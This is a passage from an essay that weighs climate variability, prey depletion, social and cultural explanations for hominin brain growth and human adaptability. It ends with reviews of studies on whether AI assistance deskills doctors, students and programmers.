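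The timing in the two cores doesn't match well. At Olorgesailie, new tools had replaced the old by 320,000 years ago, about 45,000 years before the lasting rise in variability at Chew Bahir, while people at a few Ethiopian sites kept making hand axes long after that rise. Perhaps each area had its own climate and history. That is plausible, but it makes it easier to find a match between climate and tools somewhere.

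Neither core provides much evidence about why brains grew. The Chew Bahir record begins more than a million years after the jump in brain size 1.9 million years ago, and the main change at Olorgesailie is in tools. People can greatly improve their tools without any change in their brains, as they have over the past 10,000 years.

### Why matching dates prove little

Matt Grove, an archaeologist who worked with Potts on models of variability selection, told Scientific American that every hominin genus seemed to have originated in a period of unstable climate. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the past counts as unstable. Potts and a colleague identified eight periods of high variability in the last five million years. If such periods made up 40% of the time, three events unrelated to climate would all fall inside them about one time in sixteen. Uncertain dates and some freedom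 in choosing the events make a chance match more likely.

Fossil dates are often very uncertain. The Omo I fossil is at least 233,000 years old, give or take 22,000 years. That margin is longer than a wet-dry cycle at Chew Bahir, so nobody can say whether this person lived in a wet or a dry period. A species' first appearance is even harder to date, because its oldest known fossil is almost never its first member.

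Burke, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *The archaeology of climate change*, warn that researchers have often assumed that one thing caused another because the two happened at the same time. In the examples they collect, the first stone tools coincide with a warm period, *Homo erectus* with a shift to wetter conditions, and the disappearance of the Neanderthals with the end of a cold snap. If warmth, rain, cold and instability all count, nearly every event in human evolution will coincide with one of them. Burke and colleagues want researchers to model the steps between climate and event: how a change in rainfall would alter where people could live, how many of them there were and how often they met. Archaeologists could then test the model's predictions and might find them false.

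### Can swings produce a trend?

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if every date were exact. Hominin brains grew, on the whole, for about two million years, and their size did not rise and fall with Potts's alternating periods of high and low variability. A climate that swings back and forth favours the ability to cope with swings, but Ben-Dor and Barkai don't see why it would keep pushing brain size in one direction.

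Potts partly answers this by arguing that the climate swings grew larger. If each new extreme demanded more flexibility than the last, selection would have kept favoring greater flexibility. But a large brain uses a lot of energy, so selection should have made it smaller again in the calm stretches. Instead, brain growth seems to have paused, which suggests that large brains were also useful for something that didn't depend on the climate. Ben-Dor and Barkai think Potts implicitly relies on culture to preserve the gains.

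Ben-Dor and Barkai also object that every African mammal lived through the same swings and no other became anything like human. The grouse evidence suggests that animals can meet the same conditions with a big gut, fast breeding or a big brain, depending on what they are like to begin with, so this objection may not be fatal. Hominins already walked upright and ate many kinds of food, which may have favored a big brain. As Ben-Dor and Barkai reply, though, those features then explain much of the result, and the unstable climate becomes a background condition.

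Their complaint that variability selection leaves later changes unexplained is weaker, at least for brains. The periods Potts identified end before the new tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, which began around 50,000 years ago, and before the origin of farming. But brains didn't grow during those changes, and they have become somewhat smaller since the end of the last ice age, so a theory of brain growth doesn't have to explain the invention of farming.

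Ben-Dor and Barkai credit variability selection with one clear strength, since the ancient climate can be measured from chemistry and dust, independently of hominin skulls. They conclude that instability may have made hominins flexible enough to respond to some other pressure, and they propose a candidate for that pressure.

### Ever smaller prey

One hypothesis is that early humans specialised in hunting the largest animals around. Very large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting could reduce their numbers faster than they recovered. Hunters would then have had to live on smaller prey, which was quicker, more scattered and less fatty. Catching it took better weapons, more planning and more cooperation, and as hunters improved, they depleted the next size down. Each generation's hunting therefore made food harder to get for the next. This is a form of niche construction, in which a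 species changes the environment it has to adapt to, and it would have favoured planning and cooperation more consistently than a climate that swings back and forth.

The idea makes testable predictions. For example, the average size of prey should fall before tools improve and stay about the same while tools remain unchanged. Acheulean tools changed little between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, and brain size stopped increasing for part of that time, so the average size of prey should have changed little.

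The scorecard warrants caution, however. Ben-Dor and Barkai compare the theories on five questions of their own, such as what gave the change its direction and what supplied the energy for it. By their scoring, variability selection answers one question in full, while their own hypothesis answers four in full and the other in part. They acknowledge that this tests only the structure of each theory and takes its premise for granted. The premise of their own hypothesis is disputed. J. Tyler Faith, who has also worked with Potts, reported with other colleagues in 2018 that Africa's largest plant-eaters began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, long before there is good evidence of hominins eating them. They attributed the decline to the spread of grassland.

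Evidence from Olorgesailie can't show which of the two theories is right, because the climate there became unstable at about the same time as the large mammals changed. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest looking for places where prey became smaller in a steady climate, or where the climate became unstable and prey didn't change. Until someone finds such places, the theories remain rival explanations of brain growth, although both factors could have contributed.

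### Energy, rivals and culture

Theories about diet mostly address how hominins got enough energy for larger brains. Any account of brain growth has to explain this, because the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its energy. One proposal is that richer food, such as meat, allowed the gut to shrink and freed energy for the brain, the reverse of what happened in the grouse. Another is that cooking made more of the energy in food available. Neither proposal explains what the extra brain was good for, so both are compatible with variability selection. They also offer a source for the extra energy, which variability selection lacks because an unstable climate doesn't provide extra food.

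Social explanations compete more directly with the idea that unstable conditions drove brain growth. According to the social brain hypothesis, brains grew because hominins had to keep track of allies and rivals in large groups. A related explanation is that they benefited from manipulating and deceiving one another. If everyone in a group becomes a little cleverer, nobody gains a lasting advantage, and being cleverer than the rest is still useful. This process can continue in any climate as long as the food supply can support it, so it explains a long trend more easily than climatic swings do.

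The social theory of brain growth is hard to test because nobody can count the members of a group that lived a million years ago. Researchers often estimate group size from brain size, so they can't use the estimate to explain brain size. Maslin and colleagues think that competition may have mattered most in calm, productive periods, when food was plentiful and other hominins were the main obstacle. Climate and social life could then have driven brain growth at different times. But if brains would have grown just as much in a steady climate, as a strong version of the social theory implies, instability explains very little.

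A cultural explanation is compatible with either account. Once there was a growing stock of useful knowledge, individuals who could learn more of it had an advantage, and what they added gave their descendants more to learn. This growth depends on populations being large and in contact with each other, and climate affects both population size and contact.

The biologist Mauricio González-Forero has tried to compare some of these causes in one mathematical model. In a version he published with Andy Gardner in 2018, a growing individual divides its energy between brain, body and reproduction, and uses its brain to obtain more energy. The model includes four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with others, competing with other individuals, and competing as a group against other groups. It came closest to the brain and body size of modern humans when 60% of the challenges were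 facing nature alone, 30% were facing it with others, and 10% were competition between groups. Competition between individuals didn't improve the match, because rivals' brains grew too, so each individual had to use more energy for no gain and had less left for growth.

That result counts against the simplest social theory, though it depends on how the model represents competition and energy. In 2024 González-Forero added genetics to the model and found that brains could triple in size without any direct selection for larger ones. Selection favoured genetic changes that increased fertility, and when conditions were difficult and there was culture to learn from, those changes also enlarged the brain because of the way the body develops. If something like this happened, asking what the extra brain was for may be the wrong way to look for its cause.

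In the models, the environment plays a large part in human brain growth, but it need not be unstable. The challenge of facing nature alone, which includes finding food and making tools, could be just as hard where the climate never changed. Digging up deep roots, for example, takes skill, strength and years of practice even when the dry season comes at the same time every year.

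## How adaptable humans are and why

Humans now live on almost all the land outside Antarctica. Many writers take this as a sign that humans are unusually adaptable, and credit intelligence for it. The adaptability is easier to check than its cause, because researchers can map where people live and used to live without knowing what enabled them to live there.

### The human range among mammals

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), the evolutionary anthropologist Charles Perreault asked how long a typical group of mammals would need to spread as far as humans have. He collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. Groups that are older, contain more species or vary more in body size tend to cover more land. Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026) explains that these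 three relationships let him estimate how much evolutionary change usually goes with a range of a given size.

Humans range across about 51 million square miles. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, a typical mammal lineage would have taken 88 million years to cover that much land and would have split into some 2,200 species. Humans did it in about 300,000 years and remained one species, with less genetic diversity than some single populations of chimpanzees.

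The figure of 88 million years is much less certain than the gap it describes, because age predicts range only loosely. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals*, which covers 26,345 lineages, finds that a lineage one standard deviation older than average tends to have a range only 0.16 standard deviations larger. Perreault worked with larger groups, so his relationships may be stronger, but a small error in the slope of a weak relationship greatly changes the estimated number of years.

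Lineages also don't spread at a steady pace. A group of mammals might fill a continent in two million years and then be blocked by an ocean for thirty million. Dividing its range by its age would make it look slow only because of the ocean. Perreault faced a similar problem in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) when he compared how fast tools and animal bodies change. Both seem to change faster when measured over short intervals, presumably because increases and decreases cancel out over long ones. After he accounted for this, culture still changed faster than animal bodies.

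The grey wolf is another difficult case because, without clothes or fire, this single species covers half as much land as humans do. An exceptional mammal can evidently spread far more widely than the average one. But wolves spread across the north and never settled the Congo or the Amazon, and Perreault's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for humans to look ordinary.

### Into forest and desert

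The area a species occupies is a poor guide to how many different conditions it can handle, because a large range could have similar conditions throughout. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) studied the conditions humans lived in across Africa between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago. They gathered data on 479 dated layers from archaeological sites and used a climate simulation to estimate each place's conditions at the time, including how much the temperature varied over the year, how much rain fell in the wettest quarter and how leafy the vegetation was.

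They then compared two statistical models. In the fixed-niche model, people always tolerate the same conditions, so they appear in a new place only when its climate becomes suitable. In the changing-niche model, the conditions people tolerate can change too.

Old sites survive less often than recent ones, so people could appear to have spread when more of their remains had simply survived. The researchers therefore thinned the data until every period had a similar number of layers, and repeated this 100 times with different random selections. The changing-niche model did clearly better in 91 of the 100 runs, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. This shows that the result seldom depended on which layers were dropped. It isn't a 91% probability that the niche changed, because all the runs drew on the same 479 layers. A second, independently developed climate simulation gave similar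 results.

From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of both forests and deserts, and their range grew most in West, Central and North Africa. The fixed-niche model doesn't reproduce this expansion, so a more favorable climate can't explain it. The expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, around the time when the main ancestors of today's non-Africans left the continent. Earlier groups had also left, but they contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of people alive now. Hallett and colleagues suggest that the later migrants succeeded because they could already cope with many different habitats.

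No single invention appears across Africa at the right time to explain the change. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that people in different places had probably learned different skills. He speculated that this process reinforced itself, because groups that could live in the land between them met more often and exchanged ideas.

People had lived in at least one rainforest much earlier. Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Humans in Africa’s wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago*, returned to a quarry near Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, where an earlier team had dug up stone tools. Quartz grains from the level of the deepest tools had been buried for about 150,000 years. In the nine samples examined for plant remains, 82% to 96% of the microscopic silica bodies that plants leave behind came from trees and shrubs. The sediment also held fragments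 of rainforest flowers, which had probably fallen from plants growing there. Before this study, the oldest secure evidence of people in an African rainforest was about 18,000 years old.

Nobody will be able to repeat this work at the site, because quarrying destroyed it soon after the researchers took their samples, and the tools disappeared during the civil war of 2011. The find also predates the period that Hallett and colleagues studied, and most people may still have stayed out of forests until much later, even if one group lived in one. But the find is a reason to be cautious about the date of 70,000 years, because a model can't detect early forest dwellers whose camps nobody has found.

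Some places stayed unattractive long after that. *Malaria shaped human spatial organization for the past 74 thousand years* compares a reconstruction of where African hunter-gatherers lived with one of where malaria was a persistent danger, and concludes that people probably avoided the worst areas. Both reconstructions use the same climate data, so they could share an error. The conclusion is still plausible, because protection against malaria would have been harder to invent than a warmer coat. People can feel whether a coat works, but they had no way of knowing that mosquitoes caused the disease.

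### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker, along with Cosmides and Tooby, attributes human adaptability mainly to the way individuals reason. They argue that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". In their view, other animals depend on intelligence specialized for particular problems, while people use mental models of cause and effect to devise traps, weapons and poisons that suit local conditions, and improve them by trial and error. Learning from others reduces the effort this takes.

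Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think individual intelligence gets far too much credit for human adaptability. They accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage because they inherit tools and habits that many generations have improved.

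Both sides accept that people reason and copy, but they disagree about where good designs come from, and so about how well users should understand them. If someone reasoned out each design and passed on the reasoning, users should mostly know why it works. If the designs improved through small changes over generations, users may not know why they work, or may be wrong about it.

### Marooned on King William Island

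Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles finer than the thread. They heated snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They had to make their bows from driftwood, horn and antler, which snap easily when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. A newcomer would have to get most of this right before the first winter was over.

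Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845 had an experienced commander, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped its two ships at King William Island, and every man eventually died, mostly from starvation and scurvy, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

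The comparison is imperfect. Franklin's men far outnumbered Amundsen's crew of seven, and more than a hundred were still alive when they abandoned the ships. Land that feeds small, scattered bands of expert hunters might not have fed that many people in one place, even if they had known how to live off it. People also tend to remember the expeditions that ended in disaster. The first humans to reach Australia had no locals to ask, yet their descendants still live there. Boyd and colleagues could answer that those settlers arrived as a group with a large stock of knowledge and had generations to adjust it.

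The story shows that intelligence can fail badly without local knowledge, but not that intelligence was unimportant. Amundsen had to realise that the Netsilik knew something he didn't and then learn it, whereas a chimpanzee with the same teachers would have learned very little.

Better evidence comes from the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who had generations of Arctic experience. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. This left the group with no kayaks, bows or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered that these tools existed, but for about forty years nobody managed to make them again. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.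 The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their numbers, which had been falling, began to rise.

Unfamiliar country and a lack of motive are unlikely explanations for this. The size of the group probably mattered. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that small, isolated societies tend to lose complex technology by chance and have few inventors to replace it. Suppose that one person in a thousand would work out how to build a good kayak in their lifetime. A group of 150 people then has about a 14% chance of containing such a person, while a population of 10,000 equally clever people almost certainly contains several.

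Sarah Mathew and Perreault tested the two accounts on a larger scale in 2015, using 172 Native American societies as they were when Europeans arrived. Societies in similar surroundings should behave alike if people mostly work out for themselves how to live, while societies with a shared ancestry should behave alike even in different surroundings if people mostly inherit their way of life. Cultural history usually explained more of the variation than the environment did, and some behaviour had persisted for thousands of years. This is evidence against the idea that each generation works out its own solutions, but weaker evidence against the idea that someone once reasoned well and later generations saw no need to change the result.

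### Why copying alone doesn't help

Boyd and colleagues explain why copying does not make a population more adaptable if all it does is save people the trouble of finding things out for themselves.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, and anyone can learn it on their own with an effort that reduces the gain to 0.8. Copying someone from the previous generation takes no effort, but in one generation out of ten, conditions change and everything people had learned becomes useless. The first copier in a population of learners averages 0.9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may date from before the last change. Once copiers make up five-ninths of the population, their average has dropped to the learners' 0.8, and copying stops spreading. Everyone now averages 0.8, as they did when nobody copied.

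Copying helps the population only if it improves the information that people have. One way is to copy selectively. Suppose that half the people see a clear clue and can work out the answer without effort, while the other half would need an effort of 0.4. The average effort is still 0.2, so a population that never copies still averages 0.8. But if the people who don't see the clue copy and the others work out the answer, the copiers average about 0.82 and the rest get 1, so the overall average is about 0.91.

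Copying also lets improvements accumulate, because each generation starts from a better design than the last. And people who copy whoever is most successful can pick up good methods without understanding them. The kayak keel in West Greenland developed through this kind of copying and some luck. Hunters there couldn't fire guns from their kayaks, because the kayaks veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate anyway but made it badly, and out of embarrassment they hid it below the waterline, where it turned out to work. Further small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern keel.

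Reimer was reasoning about cause and effect when he thought of a rudder, as supporters of the cognitive niche hypothesis can fairly point out. But his reasoning produced a poor device, and the decisive improvement came from people who were trying to avoid embarrassment.

In other cases, reasoning would have made things worse. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over many years. A cook who concluded that the tedious steps were unnecessary because the food tasted fine without them would slowly poison the family. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to be toxic. The women agree on the taboos but give quite different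 reasons for them.

Children seem prepared to learn this way. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy all of them, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and open the box more efficiently. Copying every step is safer, though, when preparing manioc. People who adopt customs without understanding them will also adopt some bad ones, which Boyd and colleagues think helps explain why some people risk their lives to climb icy mountains.

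### A wheel that nobody understood

Historical examples can't show how much understanding an improvement requires, because nobody tested what the inventors understood. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, published an experiment that tested the people making the improvements. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. Two things affect the speed: weights near the axle make the wheel easier to set spinning, but a weight further out on the right spoke gives it an extra push at the start.

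The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In some chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person. That didn't help, because a theory usually covered only one of the two factors, and those who inherited it tended to neglect the other.

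François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reported in 2021 that understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. They think people reason about the devices they inherit, and that other people's work mainly gives them something to reason about. The two results are hard to reconcile without more experiments. A wheel with four weights and an instant score is also unusually easy to improve without understanding it. Someone sewing a parka gets no score after each seam and may not discover a mistake until the next storm.

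Evidence from toolmakers supports a view between these two positions. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood questioned Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the bows they make and use, and found that the hunters understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. The same seems likely to be true of most technology. Many good cooks, for example, know why they brown the meat for a stew but have never wondered why they add a bay leaf.

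How much people need to understand may depend on how much their world changes. In an experiment Roberts-Gaal and colleagues reported in 2025, groups in a stable world taught one another procedures, while groups in a variable world taught goals and causes. An exact procedure is easy to follow and works as long as conditions stay the same. When they change, someone who knows what the procedure was for can devise a new one.

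Inuit knowledge seems to contain both kinds of teaching. Winter footwear had five layers in a fixed order, and since the cold comes back every year, nobody had to know why the order worked. Sea ice changes every day, so a fixed route wouldn't work. Boyd and colleagues mention that travellers judge the ice by the temperature, the recent weather, and its colour and texture. If the experiment's results hold outside the laboratory, then Pinker's side is right that causal reasoning matters most where conditions are unpredictable. But the experiment also supports Boyd's side, because the groups passed on their understanding of causes by teaching.

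### Wide-ranging species, local people

A species can have a very wide range even if few of its members could live in more than a small part of it. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* reports that the average mammal species has a range nearly 250 times as large as that of the average ethnolinguistic group (people who share a language and culture). Perreault takes the small ranges as a sign of specialisation. Animal populations usually have to be isolated before they can specialise, because interbreeding mixes their genes. In his paper, Perreault argues that human groups can specialise "even in densely populated regions", since they keep their customs while living next to one another (quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread*, 2026).

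Small territories are only indirect evidence of this, because languages split for reasons that have little to do with ecology. People in neighbouring valleys in New Guinea may speak unrelated languages yet grow the same crops. But the general point still holds, since an Inuit hunter and a Kalahari hunter would each struggle in the other's environment. This fits the claim that humans are specialised, although here the specialisation comes from upbringing and not from the limits of the brain.

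People can also spread without adapting much. *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, in Alaska Native News, describes a study of 50 early sites from Alaska to South America. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and other huge plant-eaters supplied 83% to 88% of the food of the people who lived there, although such animals were rare. Hunters in California and Maine used very similar tools because they were after the same kind of prey. The researchers think people crossed two continents so fast because they already knew how to hunt the animals that lived in every new landscape, and so didn't have to learn about each one. Their expansion was due in large part to this one speciality, which worked almost everywhere until the large animals died out, rather than to adaptability.

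### The indoor species

By 2018, 55% of the world's population lived in urban areas, and people in countries such as Canada, the United States and Britain spend about 93% of the day indoors. In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) ask whether the shift to urban, indoor life has been too fast for human biology. They hypothesise that natural selection fitted human bodies mainly to natural habitats, and that industrial ones now impair the functions needed for survival and reproduction. They cite evidence linking air pollution, noise, artificial light and microplastics to poorer reproduction, immunity and thinking, and note that stress responses seem to be switched on more often in industrialised places.

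Industrial pollution is well known to harm people, but the claim that industrial life has reduced human fitness in the evolutionary sense is much harder to defend. Before industrialisation, about half of all children died before adulthood, and in rich countries today hardly any do. Birth rates have fallen steeply, but largely because people choose to have fewer children, so a low birth rate isn't by itself a sign that their bodies are failing. Longman and Shaw propose the mismatch as a possibility and discuss experiments that could test it.

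Their worry is stronger when limited to hidden dangers that are new and spread quickly. People have adapted culturally to hidden dangers such as the cyanide in manioc, but this took many generations, as families with safer habits did better and others copied them. A new industrial chemical may be everywhere within a few decades, leaving no unexposed village nearby whose better health anyone could notice. Slow, unreasoned improvement can't work under these conditions, so people have to discover the danger by investigating causes. This makes individual reasoning, and institutions that support it, more important than they were for most of human history.

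### When adaptability belongs to a population

If people can live in so many environments mostly because of what they learn from one another, then adaptability is largely a property of populations, and it can change while their members' brains stay the same. The Polar Inuit lost much of their adaptability in one epidemic. Humans expanded into forests and deserts 70,000 years ago, long after their brains had reached roughly their present size. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that large social networks sped up the development of technology by letting people, goods and ideas move between groups. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which larger populations maintain more culture, which in turn supports larger populations. The same kind of people could therefore form either a small population with simple technology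 or a large one with advanced technology, and either condition could last.

In 2018 Derex, Perreault and Boyd reported that culture accumulates fastest in populations that are partly divided rather than fully connected. If everyone can see everyone else's work, they all tend to copy the best current design and stop exploring alternatives, one of which might have led to something better. This copying is sensible for each person, but it can make the population less adaptable.

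The geographic range of humans reflects discoveries made by many people over thousands of years, so it is poor evidence of what one mind can do. This weakens a common argument for defining intelligence as adaptation, that humans are the most intelligent animals and also live in the most places. Individual intelligence is still necessary, because someone has to notice a better bow and learn to make it. But Richerson and Boyd argue that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce better designs than any genius could.

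A population may adapt to a great change even though many of its members suffer or die, so the claim that humans will adapt, as they always have, may not reassure the people living through the change. London grew from about 1 million people in 1800 to more than 6.5 million in 1900, and for much of that time its residents drank water contaminated with sewage. Cholera broke out in 1832 and again in 1854. The city eventually adapted by building sewers and supplying cleaner water, but thousands of Londoners had already died.

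## Whether AI could reverse the human role

Several fears lie behind the idea that humans, who have long changed the world to suit themselves, may end up adjusting to a world that machines shape. One is that people could lose skills because AI gives them no reason to practise them. The Polar Inuit lost skills in a different way, when an epidemic killed those who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were as clever as before but could no longer hunt caribou. People might also start fitting their speech, habits and even their aims to whatever machines handle well. Or AI systems might do most of the reshaping and leave people to cope with the result.

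Evidence for one of these fears is not evidence for the others. A coachman in 1900 still had all his skill with horses, but he had no say in how cars would soon change the streets. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, but nobody has gained power over them as a result.

### Polyps in Poland and Norway

Doctors who perform colonoscopies search the bowel wall for small growths called polyps, and AI can now mark likely ones on the screen. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed such software and ran it on some days but not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the clinics' unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma,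 a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The detection rate fell the most, by about 12 percentage points, at the clinic where it had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier rate had been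 partly luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

With the software switched on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. That was no better than before they had any software, even though AI raises the rate by about 8 points in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also been using AI and had got worse without it. But a heavier workload could also explain the result, since it would have lowered the rate both with and without the software, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

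A Norwegian trial gives a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
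|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The apparent gain afterwards came mostly from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did fewer than 30 each in the last phase, and the gain vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The group apparently neither gained nor lost skill by using the AI, though some doctors did so few examinations that a modest change could have gone undetected.

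The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm fades once the software is gone. Someone who is used to a machine pointing things out may look less carefully on days when it is off, and start looking carefully again when it is off for good. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost ability. It could still lead to deaths, but people can recover from it. The evidence is thin either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

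### What beginners fail to learn

Experienced doctors at least have a skill to fall back on. Beginners who hand their work to a machine may never acquire one.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this danger, but also one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

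Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a reply to the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants and point out that it involved up to 1,000 statistical analyses without a clear account of how the researchers had corrected for so many. The study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few such connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity. People who used a search engine could also quote their essays as well as people who used nothing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that relying on any tool builds up a "cognitive debt". Quoting is a poor test in any case, because few people can recite a sentence that someone else wrote for them, and failing to do so doesn't make them worse writers.

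Larger experiments have since tested how people perform after AI help is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems. This removed weak solvers from the unaided group, while those in the AI group could remain because the assistant could give them the answers.

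A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse. Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so part of the difference may come from other differences between the groups, though they had done about equally well on the first test.

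The difference is probably that the people who worked alone had just practiced fractions for fifteen minutes and the chatbot users hadn't. So short a session is unlikely to have destroyed anyone's grasp of fractions, but over years of schooling, the missing practice could add up.

Programmers show the same pattern with a harder skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave or denied AI help to developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the task significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill people most need when a machine writes the code.

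But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Students who had asked the AI to explain things kept their gains. Those who had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but the advantage disappeared when they had to write alone.

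Incentives are probably one reason AI helped here but did harm with the fractions. These students earned more if they did well, whereas the people doing fractions received the same pay however many they got right. The students also had a fixed amount of time in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes warn that students at home often use AI to finish sooner, and they cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks but lowered exam results, mainly among students who seemed to have let AI do the work.

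People can learn from a machine for years if they have reason to. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose markedly after AlphaGo defeated one of the best human players in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made in the same position before, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier novelties. Because a program rated the moves, some of the improvement may come from players copying moves that programs rate highly. But professionals have to play without help, so they had good reason to understand what they copied.

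None of these experiments measured whether people had become less able to adapt to something really new, but they show that people who delegate a task miss the practice it would have given them. Across a whole population, the loss could be slow and easy to overlook until today's experts, who learned before the machines came, retire. Even then, a society with reliable machines might cope with more than its ancestors could, much as a town with piped water copes better with drought than a village where everyone can dig a well. The society would be in trouble if the machines failed or stopped serving it.

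### Wanting what the machine can do

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described what he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. This goes further than learning to use a tool. Someone who learns to type in order to write letters has changed a habit but still has the same goal. By contrast, a school might buy software to mark essays because it wants pupils to write well. The software can measure grammar, length and vocabulary. If the teachers gradually come to think that good writing is correct, long and full of rare words, they have adjusted their goal to suit the software.

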